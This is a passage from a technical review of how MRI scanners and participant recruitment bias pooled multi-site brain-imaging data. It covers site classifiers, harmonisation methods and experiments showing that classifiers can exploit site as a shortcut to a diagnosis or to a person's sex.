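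A larger study from the same group, *Computational mechanisms of neuroimaging biomarkers uncovered by multicenter resting-state fMRI connectivity variation* (Yamashita, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025), had more encouraging results. It used data from 84 travelling subjects and 29 sites. In the newer of its two travelling-subject datasets, the typical effect was 0.026 for the scanner and 0.016 for the scanning protocol, similar to the 0.019 to 0.029 for the three disorders. Differences between individuals (0.107) and between repeat scans of one person (0.138) were far larger. But a classifier for depression combines many connections, and in its output the scanner and protocol effects shrank to about a tenth of the difference due to depression.

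This result may not carry over to datasets assembled with less care, in which a classifier can use scanner differences as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The researchers had already used travelling subjects to correct the patient data, and they matched patients and controls by site as far as possible. They also measured the difference between people with and without depression in the same data they used to develop the classifier, and they acknowledge that this could exaggerate the difference.

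### Which scanner features mattered

In the 2019 study, Yamashita and colleagues also grouped the 12 sites by how similar their measurement biases were. The sites split first by phase-encoding direction, which is the direction (front to back or back to front) in which the scanner encodes position line by line. Functional images stretch or squash along this direction, especially near the base of the brain. Within those groups, the sites split by manufacturer, then by coil and scanner model. An index of each feature's contribution gave the same order:

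- phase-encoding direction, 0.039
- manufacturer, 0.032
- type of coil, 0.024
- scanner model, 0.015

The order of the last three is tentative because the features overlap. For instance, the only 24-channel coil in the pool was on the University of Tokyo's GE scanner. A standard correction for the distortion, based on a magnetic field map, reduced measurement bias by 3%. This kind of distortion affects anatomical scans much less, so phase-encoding direction may matter little for cortical thickness.

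Yamashita and colleagues subtracted their estimate of each site's measurement bias and left the sampling bias in place. They estimated the bias on half of the data and tested the correction on the other half. It reduced measurement bias by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat, which estimates the whole difference between sites without separating its causes. The comparison favoured their method because the same nine men supplied scans for both the correction and the test, while ComBat used no travelling-subject scans. On patients from outside the pool, ComBat gave the best classifier for depression and the best prediction of age, but the schizophrenia classifier performed worse with ComBat than with no correction. The travelling-subject method improved all three over no correction.

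### Whether sites draw on different populations

Sampling bias could be nothing more than luck. Ten people picked at random will differ from the general average more than 142 will, and those were the numbers of controls at the smallest and largest of the six sites. If every site draws from one population, the variance of its sampling bias should be

ξ² / N

where ξ² is the variance between people and N is the number of people at the site. Sampling bias would then fade as a site scanned more people. But if each site draws from its own subpopulation, the variance should be

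ξ² / N + σ²

where σ² is the variance between the subpopulations' averages. However many people a site scans, its bias then stays at around σ.

Yamashita and colleagues found that the second formula fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter (a corrected Akaike score of −108.8 against −96.7, where lower is better). It also made better predictions for a site left out of the fit (one-tailed p = 0.047). This evidence is weak because it comes from six data points, all for healthy controls.

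There are also two mundane explanations for a bias that does not fade. First, the equations had no term for age or sex, and the controls' average age ranged from 23 to 44 across these six sites. Some of the "subpopulations" may simply be age groups, which researchers can record and adjust for. Second, if the estimate of a scanner's bias from nine young men is slightly wrong, the model attributes the error to recruitment, and adding controls will not remove it. Still, a research institute and a hospital in different cities are unlikely to draw on identical populations, and the demographic tables suggest that they don't.

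### Brain volume and cortical thickness

These findings all concern functional connectivity, which varies a great deal between scans of the same person. Anatomical measures vary less, so the relative sizes of scanner and recruitment effects could be quite different for them.

The closest anatomical equivalent, a study by Shou and colleagues, applied a similar equation to the volumes of 82 regions. Measurement bias averaged 0.056 in standardised units. Sampling bias averaged 0.038 among the controls and 0.040 among the children with ADHD, about 70% of the measurement bias. The ratio for controls in the connectivity study was similar, at 65%.

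The agreement may be a coincidence, because the split between m and s is unreliable. Shou and colleagues estimated both biases from the children's data alone, without the travelling adults. Osaka and Chiba each had one scanner, so m and s always occurred together there, unless some of the 43 children with repeat scans moved between sites. Without such moves, the split at Osaka and Chiba depended largely on the regression's penalty.

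No study seems to have fully separated scanner effects from recruitment effects for cortical thickness. In *Comparison of traveling-subject and ComBat harmonization methods for assessing structural brain characteristics*, Maikusa, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured thickness and volume in 20 healthy people under three scanning procedures. Corrections based on these travelling subjects reduced measurement bias by up to 85%, compared with 59% for ComBat. But the study could not estimate sampling bias because it used only travelling subjects. It remains unknown how much of the difference in thickness between ordinary clinical sites comes from recruitment.

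### More sites or more people

If sites do draw on different subpopulations, adding sites helps in a way that adding people to existing sites cannot. With K sites and n people at each, the variance of the overall average is

σ² / K + ξ² / (K × n)

A larger n shrinks only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 between people and 0.2 between subpopulations:

| Design | Total people | Standard error of the average |
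|---|---|---|
| 5 sites, 200 people each | 1,000 | 0.095 |
| 5 sites, 2,000 people each | 10,000 | 0.090 |
| 50 sites, 20 people each | 1,000 | 0.042 |

Recruiting ten times as many people at the same five sites would barely improve the estimate, while spreading the original thousand people over 50 sites would cut the error by more than half. The formula assumes that the sites' biases are unrelated, which is optimistic because 50 university hospitals may all miss the same kinds of patient, and their scanners will come from a few manufacturers.

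Maikusa and colleagues estimated that a correction needs at least six travelling subjects, even when the scanners use similar settings. Sending every traveller to every site soon becomes impractical as sites are added, so in the newer project analysed by Yamashita and colleagues in 2025, each traveller visited at least three sites, including at least one of three hubs. Two scanners can then be linked through the hubs even if no traveller visited both.

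For research on diagnosis, the new sites need to scan both patients and controls. Scanning another 500 autistic people at Showa would give a more precise estimate of the combined effect of autism and Showa's sampling bias. Adding a second site with both autistic patients and controls would let researchers start separating the two.

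## Predicting which study a scan came from

Scanners and recruitment both shift brain measures, often by amounts too small to matter in a single region. A site classifier can combine many such shifts. Its accuracy depends on the number of measures and on whether the shifts resemble normal differences between people.

### How small shifts identify a site

Suppose two sites each supply half of the scans, and one region of the cortex measures d standard deviations thicker on average at the second site. The best rule for predicting the site from this measurement is a cut-off midway between the two averages. It misclassifies only people whose thickness differs from their own site's average by more than d/2 standard deviations in the direction of the other site. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below the point x standard deviations above its mean.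 For d = 0.3, the accuracy is 56%, barely better than chance. Scanning more people doesn't improve the accuracy because, as *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* explains, a larger sample can make a tiny difference statistically significant but doesn't reduce the overlap between the two groups.

Adding measures does help. If p independent measures are each shifted by d, the gap between the sites' average totals is p × d. The spread of the totals grows only with √p, because a person's random deviations partly cancel. The gap is therefore d√p standard deviations, and the best accuracy is

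Φ(d√p / 2)

With d = 0.3, ten measures give 68% and 125 measures give 95%.

Real brain measures are not independent, since people with thick cortex in one region tend to have thick cortex in others. For correlated measures, *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the separation as the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the gap between two averages with how much people vary in the direction of that gap. If every pair of measures has a correlation r and every measure shifts the same way, the best accuracy becomes

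Φ(½ × d × √(p / (1 + (p − 1)r)))

If half of the measures shift up and the other half shift down by the same amount, it becomes

Φ(½ × d × √(p / (1 − r)))

The table gives the results for d = 0.3.

| Measures | Correlation | Shift at the second site | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.3 | 56% |
| 125 | 0 | 0.3 in every region | 95% |
| 125 | 0.3 | 0.3 in every region | 61% |
| 125 | 0.3 | up 0.3 in half the regions, down 0.3 in the rest | 98% |

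When a scanner makes the whole cortex measure slightly thicker, its scans look like those of people with thick cortices, who are common at both sites. With a correlation of 0.3, a person's average over all 125 regions has a standard deviation of 0.55, so a shift of 0.3 is hard to detect. Adding more measures hardly helps, because each one mostly duplicates information from the others, and accuracy would stay at 61% even with an unlimited number. The same limit applies to groups of nerve cells whose random fluctuations are correlated. In an example in *The Geometry of Information Coding in Correlated Neural Populations* (2021), 1,000 such cells reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, compared with 1,000 if the cells were independent.

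A scanner that makes half the regions look thicker and the rest thinner produces a pattern that few brains have naturally. A classifier can subtract one half from the other, which cancels out the person's overall cortical thickness and leaves the scanner's effect. In this case, correlation between regions makes the site easier to identify because it makes this difference vary less from person to person. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) describes the same rule for nerve cells, where correlated noise makes two signals harder to tell apart when it lies along the difference between them and easier when it lies perpendicular to it.

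Uneven shifts can make scanners easier to tell apart even when they all go in the same direction. If the second scanner raised half the regions by 0.15 and the other half by 0.45, the average shift would still be 0.3, but the best accuracy would be 85% instead of 61%. Real scanners seem to shift regions unevenly. Medawar and colleagues found regional shifts in opposite directions that nearly cancelled in the whole-brain average.

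These figures assume normal distributions, equal correlations between all pairs and a classifier that is given the pattern of shifts in advance. A real classifier has to estimate the pattern from a limited number of scans, so it will usually do worse.

### Seventeen studies and 125 measures

Wachinger and colleagues based their experiment on Torralba and Efros's work on photo collections. They assembled scans of 35,320 people from 17 studies and 210 sites, processed them all with FreeSurfer 5.3, and described each scan by 55 volumes and 70 regional thicknesses. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements which study a scan came from.

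The experiment itself used fewer people. Two very large studies, ABCD and UK Biobank, would have dominated the results, so the team cut them to about 1,500 people each while keeping every site, which left 15,251 people in total. The main analysis also excluded people with a diagnosis, so that signs of disease could not help identify which study a scan came from. This left roughly 11,000 people.

The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort scans by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the hippocampus is larger than a certain volume. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the people and uses only a few randomly chosen measures at each step. The forest's prediction is the most common prediction among its trees. Wachinger and colleagues used 500 trees and the software's default settings. They trained the forest on up to 70% of the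 people, tested it on the rest, and repeated the process 50 times with different splits.

With all 125 measures, the forest identified the right study for 71.5% of people. A forest given only age and sex did so for 37.9%. Guessing among 17 equally likely studies would be right 5.9% of the time. Guessing each study as often as it occurs would be right 7.8% of the time, which is the chance level used in the paper. Always guessing the largest study would be right for about 14% of the healthy people.

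Volumes predicted the study more accurately than thicknesses did, by 7.9 percentage points with the largest training set. Volumes alone reached about 69%, so adding 70 thicknesses gained only two or three points. This fits with the measures being correlated, since a new measure adds little if it repeats information in the others. Volumes may also contain more information about who was recruited, because they depend on head size and include the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, which expand with age. Their advantage therefore doesn't necessarily mean that scanners distort them more.

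Accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training data. Wachinger and colleagues varied the training set from 0.1% of the people, or about one person per study, up to 70%. At the smallest size, volumes lost their advantage over thicknesses. Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and Rieckmann had already run the experiment in *Detect, Quantify, and Incorporate Dataset Bias* (2018) on 15 of the 17 studies, without ABCD and UK Biobank. There, volumes did no better than age and sex at the smallest training size, and each tenfold increase in the number of people then added roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. The 71.5% depends partly on how many scans were available and on an untuned classifier, so it is better read as a minimum for how much the measures reveal about which study a scan came from.

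The 15-study version covered 12,207 people and reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 42.2% from age and sex. Its classifier had fewer studies to choose from, which is an easier task, so the two results are similar. Including patients made little difference in either version. It lowered accuracy slightly in the 17-study version, so the classifier was not relying on signs of disease to identify the studies.

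### Which studies the classifier confused

The random forest almost never confused the Human Connectome Project, which scanned 1,113 healthy people, nearly all in their twenties or thirties, on one customised machine under strict rules, with another study. It often confused CORR, a collection of repeat scans from 32 sites whose participants cover a wide range of ages. Using many scanners and many kinds of participant spreads a study's scans out in the data, so they overlap with scans from other studies.

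These two cases do not separate the effect of the scanner from that of the people scanned, because the Connectome Project is uniform in both and CORR in neither. UK Biobank is more informative because its scans in this pool came from two sites with the same scanner model. The forest still confused them with scans from other studies, which Wachinger and colleagues connect with UK Biobank's size and range of ages. If a uniform scanner were enough to identify a study, the forest should have recognised UK Biobank nearly as easily as the Connectome Project.

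The forest also confused studies of similar people more often. It mixed up ABCD, ADHD-200 (a collection of scans for ADHD research) and both releases of ABIDE, which all consist largely of children and teenagers. It still recognised each ABIDE release with high accuracy, even though the two recruited similar people.

The 2018 paper also compared individual sites. For each pair, the researchers trained a model to predict age from brain volumes at one site and measured its error at the other. They used these errors to draw a map with similar sites close together. The sites fell into four clusters, mostly by age, and some were closer to sites from other studies than to those from their own. Age is bound to be prominent because the map is based on errors in predicting it, but the map does show that a single study can include very different groups of people.

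In the first ABIDE release, the same paper measured how much of the variation in three deep brain structures was associated with site, in a model that also included age, sex and diagnosis. Site accounted for 20.9% of the variance in the putamen, 23.7% in the amygdala and 32.7% in the nucleus accumbens. The worked example's shift of 0.3 standard deviations between two equally sized sites would account for only about 2%, so the real differences in these structures are much larger, and a classifier needs fewer measures to tell the sites apart. The accumbens also changed the most of any structure when Alelyani and colleagues scanned the same people on two machines, so the scanner is a likely contributor to the site differences.

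### Whole images from 41 sites

Wachinger and colleagues gave their classifier a table of numbers, whereas Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, gave theirs the images themselves and asked it to identify the individual site. They had 1,880 T1-weighted scans from 41 sites in 12 studies, collected for research on Parkinson's disease, and 46% of the people scanned were patients. The team removed the skull from each image, evened out gradual changes in brightness, and aligned the image with a standard brain, or atlas, by shifting, rotating, stretching and shearing the whole image. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, a model that learns to detect small local patterns and combines them into larger ones. The team trained it on 80% of each site's scans and tested it on the other 20%.

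The network identified the correct site for 85% of the test scans. Souza and colleagues then tried two ways of removing the information it might have been using.

They first applied histogram matching, a simple form of harmonisation that adjusts a scan's voxels until their overall distribution of brightness matches that of a reference image, in this case the atlas. If a site's scans are all a little dark, this corrects them. Accuracy stayed at 85%. The method changes all voxels of a given brightness in the same way, regardless of location, so it cannot correct for a coil that brightens one side of the head or a gradient that stretches the image.

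Their second approach discarded brightness. A program warped each brain until its details matched the atlas, and the researchers kept only a map of how much each spot had to expand or shrink, recorded as the logarithm of the local change in volume. A spot twice as large as in the atlas has a value of about 0.69, a spot half as large has −0.69, and a spot of the same size has zero. The network still identified the correct site for 54% of the scans from these deformation maps.

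The remaining 54% may come from the scanners as well as from people's anatomy. The program that warps the brain aligns it by brightness, so a scanner that changes the contrast at a tissue border can also change the warp, much as it moves the borders that FreeSurfer draws. Geometric distortion by the scanner also goes straight into the map. The network relied most on the ventricles and the grooves of the cortex, which change with age but are also hard to align, and Souza and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

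As a control, the researchers divided the same scans at random into ten artificial sites and trained new networks to tell these apart. Accuracy was about 10%, as expected from guessing. This is a good check that the method does not score above chance on meaningless labels. The 10% isn't a baseline for the 85%, though, because there were 41 real sites and they varied in size. A network that always predicted the largest site would have an accuracy equal to that site's share of the scans, and plain accuracy gives large sites more weight. The network trained on deformation maps identified only 18 of the 41 sites precisely.

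The accuracy also varied with the kind of person in the scan:

| Input | All scans | Parkinson's patients | Healthy people | Under 60 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 85% | 75% | 93% | 81% | 86% |
| Histogram-matched images | 85% | 77% | 92% | 80% | 87% |
| Deformation maps | 54% | 32% | 74% | 36% | 60% |

The gap between patients and healthy people is probably due partly to how the studies recruited. OASIS, for example, supplied many scans from a single site, all of healthy people, which gave the network many examples of that site to learn from. The Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), which recruits mainly newly diagnosed patients, accounts for 24 of the 41 sites, and the network often mistook one PPMI site for another. PPMI's sites mostly use their own local scan settings, so a shared protocol is unlikely to explain these errors. Similar patients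 or too few scans per site are more likely explanations.

Some traces of a scan's origin were unrelated to the people scanned. Scans from BIOCOG, one of the five sites that the network identified very well from all three kinds of input, contained ring-shaped artefacts. A careful human can see such artefacts, and a network can use them as easily as it uses anatomy.

### What a recognisable study does and does not prove

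Brain measures predicted a scan's study with 71.5% accuracy, while age and sex predicted it with only 37.9%. Wachinger and colleagues argue that there must therefore be another source of bias, such as measurement bias or confounding. The gap shows that brain measures contain information about the study beyond age and sex, but that information didn't necessarily come from the scanner.

Recruits differ in more than age and sex, as LeWinn and colleagues' reweighted sample of American children showed. Two studies of 25-year-olds could have the same age and sex distributions even if one recruited from a university and the other from a job centre. A classifier that told their scans apart by real differences in anatomy would be detecting sampling bias.

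Subtracting 37.9 from 71.5 also doesn't give the scanner's share. Age can be estimated only roughly from a brain scan, so the forest given brain measures lacked some of the information the other forest had. It may have got fewer than 37.9 points from age and sex, and more than 33.6 from everything else. Gains in accuracy from different sources also can't simply be added. In the worked example, one measure raised accuracy six points above chance, but 125 measures raised it 45 points above chance rather than 750.

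In some datasets, scans with different labels were also processed with different software versions. Wachinger and colleagues avoided this by using one version of FreeSurfer throughout. In *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024) collected scans of healthy people from 36 sites and used version 5.1 for the first release of ABIDE, version 5.3 for two other datasets and version 7.1.1 for the rest. They treated the version as part of the site effect, which is reasonable when the aim is to remove that effect, but their classifier could have separated some sites by software alone.

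The study by Marzi and colleagues is still useful because it dealt with age more strictly. They gave a classifier only 11 measures: the average thickness of the whole cortex, each hemisphere and each lobe. In children aged 5 to 13, whose ages overlapped substantially between sites, the classifier identified which of 11 sites a scan came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.45, compared with 0.09 for guessing. Across all 36 sites and all ages, its balanced accuracy was 0.28, compared with 0.03 for guessing.

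To test whether age could explain this, they shuffled the site labels thousands of times, but only among people in the same five-year age band. This kept the link between age and site but removed any other. The classifier did significantly better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so age differences between the bands cannot be the whole explanation. However, the brain changes quickly in childhood, so five years is a wide band for children, and the shuffling did not keep boys and girls separate. A stricter test matches the people at two sites on both age and sex before training the classifier.

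Marzi and colleagues also found that the site effect varied a good deal between regions, even after adjusting for age and sex. In the children, site accounted for 57% to 59% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the thickness of the temporal lobes, but only 21% to 34% in the frontal lobes. This suggests that the uniform shift in the worked example, which was so hard to detect, is unusual in practice. It doesn't prove that the sites' shifts were uneven, because the percentages measure them only relative to the spread between people.

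Together with the travelling-subject studies, these results make it very likely that scanners contribute to the accuracy of site classifiers, but how much they contribute in any one pooled dataset remains unclear. Adjusting for age and sex narrows the possible explanations but does not separate the scanner's effect from other differences between the people scanned at each site.

### An attempt to tell causes from confounders

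Because a classifier can show only an association, Wachinger and colleagues also looked for a way to detect confounding between brain volumes and an outcome, such as a memory score. Researchers can normally adjust only for confounders they have measured, but the team wanted a method that would work even when the confounder was unknown.

Their method assumes that the true causal account of some data is also the one that describes it most briefly. They compared a causal model, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the brain volumes plus noise, with a confounded model, in which a few hidden factors generate both the volumes and the outcome. The method calculates how long a description each model needs, then subtracts the causal length from the confounded length. A positive result favours the causal model and a negative one favours confounding.

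For scores on a dementia test in ADNI, the method favoured confounding because the confounded description was shorter than the causal one (18,782 versus 20,238). An earlier version, *Quantifying Confounding Bias in Neuroimaging Datasets with Causal Inference* (Wachinger, Gutierrez Becker and colleagues, 2019), took age and sex as possible causes of brain volume. The relationship looked most causal in the Human Connectome Project, which used a single scanner. In five other studies the average result was zero or negative, which the paper attributes to a mixture of sites and scanners. That explanation does not fit all five, because the paper's table lists only one site for COBRE, a study of schizophrenia.

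The method assumes that every relationship is linear, that the variables are continuous and roughly normal, and that at least one of the two models it compares is a good approximation to the truth. Wachinger and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions cannot be tested and that the results cannot be checked, because nobody knows the true effects. In one analysis, they treated brain volumes as the possible causes and age as the outcome. After harmonisation, the method favoured the causal model in two studies, even though the size of a person's hippocampus cannot cause their age. The score shows only which of two simple models compresses the data better, which is weak evidence about causes and even weaker evidence about whether a scanner is the hidden factor.

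### Site information inside a disease classifier

A disease classifier might ignore traces of the site. Souza and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested, in their 2023 study, whether a model for diagnosing Parkinson's disease would use those traces.

In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues used scans from 41 sites to train a network to separate Parkinson's patients from healthy people, which it did with 74% accuracy. They then froze the network and replaced only its last layer with a new one, trained to predict either the site or the scanner model from the features the network had already computed. The new layer identified the site with 71% accuracy and the scanner model, out of 19, with 79%. The researchers chose when to stop training by looking at performance on the test set, a form of data leakage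 that probably raised these figures somewhat.

So the disease classifier had kept a great deal of information about the site, but it may not have used that information for diagnosis. Some of a network's features will reflect the scanner simply because the scanner affects the whole image. According to *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a model's output can reveal the site even before any pretraining, so a comparison with an untrained network would have been valuable here.

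Souza and colleagues used a mediation analysis to look for signs that the network used site information in its diagnoses. The analysis splits the link between a person's true diagnosis and the predicted one into a direct part and a part that runs through the site the network appeared to recognise. The two were almost equal, at 1.490 for the direct part and 1.499 for the site part. Souza and colleagues make rather too much of this difference, given standard errors of more than 0.2. For the scanner model, the direct part was clearly larger, at 2.003 against 0.728.

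A more basic problem with the analysis is that the recognised site and the predicted diagnosis come from the same features. Suppose a patient with mild disease has a brain that looks healthy. The network may therefore predict "healthy", and the new layer may assign the scan to OASIS for the same reason, since everyone from OASIS was healthy. The recognised site would then appear to explain the wrong diagnosis even though it had no effect on the prediction.

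## Experiments that tie the site to the outcome on purpose

Souza and colleagues found a lot of site information in their Parkinson's classifier but could not establish whether it affected the diagnoses. According to the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), stronger evidence comes from manipulating the suspected cue or breaking its link with the label. Experimenters can control that link by choosing which people to include from each site. Many use sex or age as the label instead of a disease, because the correct answer is known for everyone.

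### What a model can score from the site alone

Suppose a model recognises every site perfectly but knows nothing about the disease. Its best strategy is to give everyone at a site whichever label is more common there. If a site supplies a share w of all the people in the dataset, and a share p of its own people are cases, the model's accuracy is

Σ w × max(p, 1 − p)

with the sum running over all the sites. For two sites of equal size, one with 80% cases and the other with 20%, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 80%. If one site has only cases and the other only controls, it gives 100%. If half the people at every site are cases, it gives 50%, however easy the sites are to tell apart.

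Testing on a random split would give an accuracy of 80% or 100%, but the same model would be only 50% accurate at a new hospital with equal numbers of cases and controls.

Using the site to predict the outcome is sometimes reasonable. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* (Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda, 2017) defines a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the outcome differs between the sample and the population where the model will be used. If 80% of the people scanned at a clinic really do have the disease, a model used only at that clinic is right to favour a diagnosis. This becomes a problem when the model is used elsewhere, or when the 80% only reflects how researchers put the dataset together.

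### Two studies with similar scanners

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, began with two sites that were about as alike as real data allow. They used 296 people from UK Biobank and 296 from Cam-CAN, a study of ageing in Cambridge, matched on age and sex, with 146 women in each group. Both studies used 3 tesla Siemens scanners (a Skyra and a Trio) with 32-channel coils, 1 mm voxels and similar settings.

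The team first trained random forests to tell which study a scan came from. They prepared the images much as Souza and colleagues did, and also rescaled the voxel values to a common mean and spread. They aligned each brain with a standard one using either rigid alignment, which only shifts and rotates the brain, or affine alignment, which also stretches and shears it so that all brains end up about the same size. They also tried maps of the probability that each voxel is grey matter, made with the programs SPM12 and FAST.

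| Input | Alignment | Study identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Brain images | rigid | 96.96% |
| Brain images | affine | 98.82% |
| Grey-matter maps, SPM12 | rigid | 80.24% |
| Grey-matter maps, SPM12 | non-linear | 96.62% |
| Grey-matter maps, FAST | rigid | 93.24% |

The origin of the scans could still be detected after careful preparation, and closer alignment made this easier. Non-linear alignment, which also warps local details, raised accuracy on the SPM12 maps by 16 percentage points. Glocker and colleagues suggest that interpolation may be the cause. An aligned brain no longer fits its original grid of voxels, so the software computes each new value from several old ones, which blurs the image slightly. If two studies place the head differently within the grid, the blur could differ between them.

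Another possible explanation is that alignment removes differences in anatomy between people that would otherwise help to hide a scanner's consistent pattern. The results fit either explanation.

Matching rules out age and sex as the reason the forest could separate the studies, but not other differences between the volunteers, so the 97% may not be purely a scanner effect.

### Making sex depend on the site

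Glocker and colleagues then trained forests to predict a person's sex, and varied only how many men and women came from each study.

| Training and test data | Rigid | Affine |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, matched | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Cam-CAN only | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| One study 80% women, the other 80% men | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
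| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

With rigid alignment, accuracy for predicting sex in the matched pool was 82.6%, between the results for the two studies on their own. A random forest could identify the study from the same images 97% of the time, but this did not inflate the accuracy for sex, because knowing the study did not help predict a person's sex. A recognisable site can inflate accuracy in this way only if it is linked to the outcome.

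When the researchers took all the women from one study and all the men from the other, accuracy rose by 12 points. The scanners, software and type of classifier were the same as before, so nearly all of the increase must have come from the link between study and sex, not from the forest getting better at recognising sex. Accuracy stayed below both the 100% that the formula allows and the 97% for identifying the study, probably because this arrangement left only 296 people for training and testing.

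The 80/20 split raised accuracy by 3.3 points. This increase could be chance, because the standard error of each score is around two points with a few hundred people, and Glocker and colleagues reported a single figure for each arrangement. The larger increases in the other arrangements make it more believable.

They did not test the forests from the unbalanced arrangements on balanced data, so the experiment measures how much the link inflates accuracy but not how much it would reduce accuracy at a new site. More recent designs include that test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) used training sets in which the label and the confounder agreed in 95% of cases, then tested the models on balanced data and on data with the link reversed. A model that relied only on the confounder would score 50% on the balanced data and far less on the reversed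 data. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) unbalanced its training sets by sex or race instead of site, and concluded that both can become shortcuts in classifying Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI.

### Why a weaker signal makes the site matter more

Affine alignment removes most of the difference in brain size between men and women. It lowered accuracy for the matched pool from 82.6% to 79.7%, as expected when a useful cue is removed. But the link between study and sex inflated accuracy more than it had without alignment, by 5 points with the 80/20 split and by 19 points when the link was complete.

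If 80% of the people scanned at a site are men, the site alone gives odds of 4 to 1 that a scan from there shows a man. The model will predict "female" only if the anatomical evidence outweighs those odds. Many women's scans provide enough evidence when anatomy is a strong guide to sex, but few do when it is a weak one, and the model then labels nearly everyone at the site male.

The table shows this for an ideal classifier that knows the site exactly and combines it with a normally distributed signal from the anatomy. The classifier is trained on two equal sites with an 80/20 split.

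| Accuracy from anatomy alone | Random-split test at the 80/20 sites | Same model, both sites balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 87% |
| 80% | 86% | 73% |
| 70% | 82% | 59% |
| 60% | 80% | 50% |

In the bottom row, the anatomy alone would have given 60% accuracy, but the link between site and outcome leads the model to rely almost entirely on site. This inflates its measured accuracy to 80%, though it does no better than guessing on balanced data. For Glocker and colleagues' two matched scores, the same calculation predicts 88% with rigid alignment and 86% with affine alignment, slightly above the 85.9% and 84.8% they measured. A small gap is expected, because a forest trained on a few hundred scans is unlikely to combine the cues perfectly.

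Affine alignment also made the studies slightly easier to tell apart, so the experiment changed two things at once. *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems* (Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu, 2019) used artificial data to vary the two separately. Each case had 100 features of random noise. The class shifted some features and the confounder shifted others, by amounts that were set independently. For a confounder of a given strength, confounding was worse when the class was harder to detect.

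They measured it with a Confounding Index. Let b be the strength of the link in the training data, where 0 means balanced, 0.6 corresponds to an 80/20 split and 1 means a complete link. For each b, they trained a classifier and tested it twice, once on people for whom the link ran the same way as in training and once on people for whom it was reversed. The index is the gap between the two results, averaged over all strengths:

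∫₀¹ [AUC(same) − AUC(reversed)] db

The measure is 0 if the confounder has no effect on the classifier and approaches 1 if the classifier's predictions depend entirely on it. The researchers repeat the calculation after reversing the link between the confounder and the outcome in the training data, and keep the larger value.

Ferrari and colleagues applied the index to telling autistic people from controls, using 296 FreeSurfer measures from the two ABIDE releases. The index for site was higher than for sex and comparable to that for an age difference of about 11 years, which exceeded 0.6. An average gap of 0.6 could mean an AUC of 0.8 when the link holds and 0.2, far worse than guessing, when it is reversed. The ranking of the variables is rough because matching people on everything else left small samples, with about 150 people in the comparison for sex.

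The index measures how badly site could mislead a classifier if site and outcome were strongly linked. By design, it does not depend on how strongly they are linked in ABIDE.

### Training on one scanner and testing on another

The last two rows of Glocker and colleagues' results involve a different problem. A forest trained only on Cam-CAN cannot learn a link between study and sex, because all its training data come from one study. If it does worse on UK Biobank, the likely reason is that the measurements differ between the two studies.

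With rigid alignment, each forest scored about 3 points lower on the other study than a forest trained on that study. With affine alignment, the drop was 7 points for the forest trained on Cam-CAN and 16 for the one trained on UK Biobank. Brain size differs a good deal between the sexes and probably changes little between two similar scanners, so it remains a useful predictor in the other study. Affine alignment removes it, and the forest then has to rely on subtler differences that a scanner can more easily disturb.

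The forest's confidence did not indicate that its accuracy had dropped. Within UK Biobank, the affine-aligned forests assigned their predictions an average probability of 0.63 and were right 81% of the time. On Cam-CAN, the average probability rose to 0.68 while accuracy fell to 62%.

An experiment with head CT, which builds images from X-rays, found the same kind of failure on a task with a known answer. Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020), in *Name that manufacturer*, took 782 scans from two hospitals, half from GE scanners and half from Siemens scanners, with similar ages and sexes in each half. They inserted an artificial sphere into half of the scans to imitate a tumour or a bleed, and made the task harder by using more spheres that were small and faint. These are the results for networks trained only on GE scans:

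| Task | Accuracy on GE | Accuracy on Siemens | Siemens scans without a sphere labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.6% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| Medium | 92.5% | 70.0% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 88.1% | 67.9% | 45.8% |

On Siemens scans, the networks still found about 90% or more of the spheres, but they also reported spheres in many scans that had none. This is consistent with every scan's score shifting while the cut-off stayed the same. Performance dropped by 15 points on the easy task and by more than 20 on the other two, so a weak signal was again more vulnerable.

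Networks trained only on Siemens scans, by contrast, did equally well on both manufacturers' scans in the easy task and 6 points better on GE scans in the medium one. Training was unstable, and Biondetti and colleagues kept only the best six of many networks for each setting, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Still, the experiment suggests that good transfer from one scanner to another is weak evidence of good transfer in the reverse direction.

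### Predicting age from a biased sample

Rao and colleagues trained models on biased samples and tested them on unbiased ones to measure the effect on performance, which Glocker and colleagues' sex experiment had not measured. They used scans of 272 healthy people aged over 47 from IXI, a public collection. About two thirds came from Guy's Hospital in London, which used a 1.5 tesla Philips scanner, and the rest from Hammersmith Hospital, which used a 3 tesla one. Age did not differ significantly between the hospitals in the full group.

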